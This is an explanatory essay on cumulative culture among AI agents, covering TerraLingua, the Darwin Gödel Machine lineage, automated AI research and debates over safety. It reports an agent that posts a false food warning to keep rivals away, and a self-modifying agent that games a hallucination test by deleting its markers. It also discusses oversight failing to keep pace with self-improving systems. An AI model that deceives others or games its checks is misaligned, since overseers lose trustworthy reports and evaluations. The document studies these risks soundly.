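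A second language model, the "AI Anthropologist", later reads the logs without affecting the world. It scores each artifact's novelty against everything written before it, so "Hello, I'm alive!" got the top score because it was written early. It also infers which earlier artifacts each new one drew on. In one lineage, records of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that included other agents' food maps.

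The researchers ran each of eight settings five times and stopped any run that reached 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for six of the settings.

| Setting | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Core: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
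| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents cannot perceive existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

In *TerraLingua*, agents urged to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to gather food and soon died out. Lineages stayed shallow when agents could not perceive artifacts, which is the clearest evidence that agents passed on knowledge through artifacts. The longest lineage averaged 175 steps of descent in the core setting and 102 with plentiful food, even though populations with plentiful food produced about five times the share of highly novel artifacts. The paper concludes that novelty isn't enough for open-endedness, because innovations must also persist and later agents must build on them.

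The effect of scarcity is less certain than these figures suggest. The setting with plentiful food also gave agents a longer view of the past, which shortened survival when the researchers tested it separately. The core populations also lasted four times as long, so their lineages had more time to deepen.

The notes did not clearly help anyone survive, either. Populations that could not read them lasted longest, probably because their agents had less to process, according to the paper. In Henrich's account of human culture, by contrast, people depend on inherited knowledge to survive. Written knowledge can also be false. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south and, according to its recorded reasoning, did so to keep others away from its path.

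### Agents that inherit code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's program accumulate changes, whereas in TerraLingua the program stays fixed and culture accumulates in the world. Clune was a senior author, and several of the team worked at Sakana AI in Tokyo. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

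The system starts with one coding agent, a fixed language model with a small amount of code that gives it tools. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits a copy of its code to add it. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

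After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad change made every later improvement harder. The archive let the system return to earlier versions and build on ones that looked like failures, and the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent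 scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%.

Inheritance here is closer to genetics than to culture, because a child starts as a copy of its parent with one change and learns nothing by watching others. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) added something closer to social learning. When two agents from different lines have tried the same task, the one that failed can study the other's attempt and use it to change its own code, without copying the other's code. This helps because a single failure has many possible causes, and a successful attempt at the same task rules some of them out. The system also compares one agent's attempts at different tasks. Using both comparisons, it raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The starting model was much stronger than in the 2025 experiment, so the scores don't show how much the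 new method contributed. Later generations also have little room left to improve on Polyglot.

Other successors change the search method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of research, guides evolution by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents still followed a hand-written procedure for finding improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, and their agents invented a persistent memory and a record of which changes had worked. The researchers then took procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards and applied them to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds these procedures produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original procedure's median stayed at 0, partly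 because its agents never learned the required answer format.

That advantage shrank. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could keep changing, the systems with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited procedure therefore gave a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the level the systems could eventually reach. The researchers state that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, since the tasks, the scoring and the underlying model all stayed fixed.

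### From archives to companies

In June 2026 Sakana AI set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems. The company describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as one of the precursors to the laboratory's work. It aims for methods that need few trials, because Japan has less computing power than the United States or China. It also reports failures from two years of building such systems, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but then failed in real use.

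Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the 2024 definition of open-endedness, are among the founders of Recursive. Four of its employees co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's lead investors. The company's system proposes an idea, runs the experiment, checks whether cheating or chance explains the result, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. It keeps useful findings from earlier experiments and combines promising branches, much as the archives do.

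Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a system that set new records on three benchmarks. The first task was to train the best possible small language model in five minutes on a single chip. The system's model scored 0.9109 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The previous best, 0.9372, came from a shared project of several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. On the second benchmark, the system cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the third, it raised the average efficiency score of 235 programs for graphics chips from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

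The system also restarted the five-minute task from a much cruder design and still beat the shared project's best result, reaching 0.9344. Recursive cautions that this may not be independent rediscovery, because the underlying models may already have learned many of the published techniques. The company's stated aim is open-ended AI, but people chose these three targets and how to score them, partly because the targets give quick, clear feedback.

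## Could cumulative machine culture speed up AI capabilities?

Recursive's system set its records on small, well-defined tasks. Some researchers worry about where such a process could lead if it continues. Machines that learn from one another, and keep what they learn, might gain abilities faster than people can make those abilities safe. The argument has four premises:

1. Cumulative culture raised human capabilities far faster than genes could.
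2. Engineers can give machines the same ingredients.
3. Machines copy faster and more exactly than people.
4. Safety work and oversight would not keep pace.

The argument uses human history only as a guide to what machines might do, so someone who rejects the comparison could still accept the conclusion for other reasons.

### The sharp left turn

People today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. Most of what humans have learned to do since then came through culture. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls a similar jump in AI a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will eventually begin to master many fields at once, well beyond its training, and that the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable will then fail.

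Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that culture made human progress much faster but denies that we can learn anything about AI from this. In his account, what an animal learns dies with it, and it passes on only its genes. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years. If even one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this view, human progress sped up because culture preserved some of the learning that would otherwise have been lost with each generation.

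AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of short-lived learners. They do train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing all the earlier work would add comparatively little. Pope therefore doesn't think there is a large amount of wasted learning for a machine culture to recover.

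Critics dispute the history because animals could pass on what they learned, including through imitation and parental teaching, long before humans did. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing, which suggests substantial machinery for copying. If animals could already transmit knowledge this way, the ability to do so can't explain the human take-off. Perhaps some early invention, such as symbolic language, started a second evolutionary process that ran on brains instead of genes. Pope's side can answer that imitation conveys little information compared with speech, which can also explain why a method works.

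Nobody knows which change started human culture, so the history can't support a confident forecast of a jump in AI capabilities or rule one out. Pope goes further and says that if the human mechanism doesn't apply to AI, forecasters should stop citing evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would exclude most arguments from past cases.

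Pope thinks AI could still take off quickly by other routes. AI systems might do AI research, or they might seek out new data to train on. He considers the second route more like human culture, and also riskier, because models get their values mostly from their data. He expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans.

### From small tasks to a working culture

Besides passing knowledge on, the members of a cumulative culture must tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. A reader commenting on Pope's post said that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. The reader thought that the language models of 2023 had no comparable ability. Pope replied that a system can teach itself if it is better at judging its own output than at producing it. It can then make many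 attempts and learn from the best.

Researchers have built each ingredient of cumulative machine culture separately, but on small tasks such as guessing digits, visiting a few spheres or repairing software that came with tests. They also supplied a score for every task, whereas people who run a business or choose a research direction have to judge ideas without one.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a much larger example, in which OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 writing it as a computer-checked proof. Groups of agents are therefore no longer limited to toy tasks. But mathematics has an exact test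 of success, which most fields lack. Lo and Zhao also don't compare the result with that of agents working separately, so it's unclear how much the sharing contributed.

### Exact copies and the loss of variety

A person needs about two decades to learn what their culture teaches, but engineers can copy a trained model like any other file, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

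Copies of one model have little to teach one another at first because they all learned from the same human text. An agent gains only from what another copy has found out since training, such as the result of an experiment or an approach that failed. The speed of a machine culture therefore depends on how fast agents can make discoveries as well as how fast they can share them. For example, an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. Pope likewise expects that AI systems will find it hard to become competent in a new field without gathering data from it.

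Very accurate copying may also remove the variety that accumulation needs. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, studied this problem with a model that Henrich published in 2004. Everyone in a generation tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is z. Most fall short by about α, but results vary with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass their teacher. A learner's new skill z′ follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts:

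z′ ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

If N people learn from the same teacher, the best of them surpasses the teacher by β(ln N + 0.58) − α on average, where α is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher and β measures how much learners vary. If N is 1,000, α is 5 and β is 1, the typical learner ends up 5 points below the teacher and the best about 2.5 points above. If a new tool halves both α and β, the typical learner ends up only 2.5 points below, but the best is only about 1.2 points above. Average skill rises at once, but if each generation learns from the best of the previous one, later generations improve half as fast.

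Zhong and colleagues applied the model to people who use generative AI. They assumed that letting AI do the work halves both the learning error and the spread, while taking advice from AI but doing the work oneself cuts the error by 20% and the spread by only 5%. Populations that let AI do the work led at first, but those that only took advice overtook them after 18 generations. In the example above, taking advice would raise the best learner's gain from 2.5 to about 3.1, so help from AI doesn't always slow accumulation. But letting AI do the work benefits each individual more, so it spreads in a mixed population even though it slows everyone's progress later. Taking advice can prevail if people learn mostly within their own group and the groups compete.

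The size of each effect is an assumption, and the learners are people, not AI agents. Agents that copy other agents needn't depend on copying errors for variety. Cells copy genes almost perfectly, and occasional mutations are enough for evolution. Engineers can also build in variety, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. They do have to add it deliberately, since language-model agents in the slot-machine experiment stopped trying new machines when they could watch their peers.

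### Would safety work keep pace?

Lo and Zhao's own contribution is a mathematical comparison of three ways to adapt. An individual takes one action with probability f and another with probability 1 − f. The best choice of f is p, the probability that the first action will pay off. The population's loss from choosing badly, which they call growth regret, is

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

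It equals zero when f = p. In their example, p shifts from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. The table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to 1% of its starting level.

| Mechanism | How behaviour improves | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Better-adapted individuals leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned | 22 |
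| Agent-directed, 1 variant | Individuals also search for a better version of themselves before learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | The same, choosing the best of ten versions | 3.9 |

Culture most resembles the Lamarckian case, but the ranking depends on how well individuals learn. In the example, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. If it closed less than about 7.8%, the Lamarckian population would adapt more slowly in the long run than the Darwinian one.

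The important result for safety is that when a faulty test guides search and learning, agents approach the wrong answer as quickly as they would have approached the right one. If the right value is 0.6 but the test favours 0.5, their scores keep improving as they approach 0.5, but the real loss never disappears. Searching more widely only gets them to 0.5 sooner. Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

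In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population because a few individuals who behaved correctly from the start leave more offspring. The correction can take a very long time when the test is only slightly wrong. AI developers can't count on having such a group, which is a good reason to accept Lo and Zhao's conclusion that independent evaluation must keep pace with the agents.

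Many AI researchers doubt that cumulative machine culture will speed up AI capabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, which would leave outsiders less to inspect.

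The researchers disagreed about how fast this would happen. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through professional contacts, so the proportions don't represent the whole field. The interviews also predate the events of 2026.

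In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The rise doesn't show that machine culture is speeding up research, because Anthropic's models also became stronger over those months, and a stronger model does better research even if it inherits nothing from other agents. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and change only what the agents inherit. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something like this on coding tasks and found a large gain, but the procedures that agents inherited in *Hyperagents* mainly gave them a head start. Stronger models probably explain most of Anthropic's figure, since agents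 could already leave notes and reuse code in February. The two causes also overlap, because if Claude's research helps train the next Claude, the new model inherits part of its strength from that research.

Faster capabilities research needn't outpace safety if existing safety methods keep working on new models. Pope listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no method to conflict badly with any advance. For example, a method that trains models on human ratings should need only ordinary engineering to work on a new design. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, and urged researchers to test each method with each advance. Others argue that values may generalise further than abilities, because people can oppose an engineered plague without knowing how to make one.

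Those examples come from advances that people made and could inspect. A system that makes its own discoveries also gains options that nobody considered when training it. Experiments will expose its false beliefs, but nothing in nature corrects a bad goal in the same way. Tests of Pope's pairs would be useful, but they wouldn't settle what happens in a system that keeps changing.

### Clune's reasons to worry, and to publish

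Clune warned of several dangers of AI-generating algorithms in the paper that proposed them. Such an algorithm is designed to start a runaway process that ends in greater than human intelligence. Researchers might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power before they realised what they had. Clune imagined a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find that it has produced sentient life. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first.

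Clune also worried that a simulated world built on ruthless competition might produce agents that are violent or deceptive because those traits help them win. If competition were also the quickest way to general AI, or people thought it was, somebody would be tempted to use it. The resulting AI would probably be harder to understand than one that engineers had built piece by piece, although Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks might become so opaque that the difference would hardly matter.

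Clune's last concern was for the agents. Evolution on Earth produced intelligence through an enormous amount of animal suffering, and a simulation that repeated the process might cause suffering too if its agents could feel. Clune asked whether society should ban research into algorithms that cause such suffering. He considered it risky for his career even to raise such ideas.

Clune explained in the paper why he published anyway. He believed that technology does more good than harm, though AI might be an exception. He thought society could prepare better if it knew about this path, and he couldn't imagine people leaving it alone if it proved to be the fastest. These are reasons to warn people, but he also asked for a substantial increase in investment, which could bring the danger sooner if the path is dangerous and safety work needs time. His case for more investment rests on his judgement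 that the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks.

### Steering an open-ended system

People run an open-ended system to get things they didn't think of, so they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can control such a system's creativity productively and predictably. They suggest that AI researchers learn from artificial life, a field that has long studied systems that keep innovating.

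*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance for an open-ended system becomes outdated, so people would have to keep updating it for as long as the system ran. Classical alignment work assumes a system that pursues a fixed goal specified by people, but an open-ended system has no such goal. Its aims can change as it runs, and they may emerge from the interaction of agents, tools and environments rather than from any single part that an engineer could correct.

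Hughes and colleagues connect safety to their definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer can learn from what the system makes. If its products become too complex for people to follow, people can no longer oversee it, and it stops being open-ended for them. They therefore want systems that explain their discoveries and bring unexpected ones to people's attention. Developers have a reason to keep people informed, because a discovery nobody understands is of little use. This incentive doesn't protect people by itself, though, since a system they can't follow may keep running and acting. They also warn that systems that are safe separately may cause trouble together.

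Machine culture might even make some safety work easier. When agents pass on knowledge as written notes or code, people can read it before the next generation does. People could allow only tested items into a shared library and delete any that turned out to be harmful. A lesson stored in a network's weights is much harder to find and remove. Agents could also learn to choose whom they copy more carefully, which might have stopped the GoalCycle3D agent from following a demonstrator that kept losing points.

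Readable notes aren't necessarily honest, as the false warning about food in TerraLingua showed. There may also be too many for developers to read. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about a century of running time, so developers would have to trust other models to read most of what the agents wrote.
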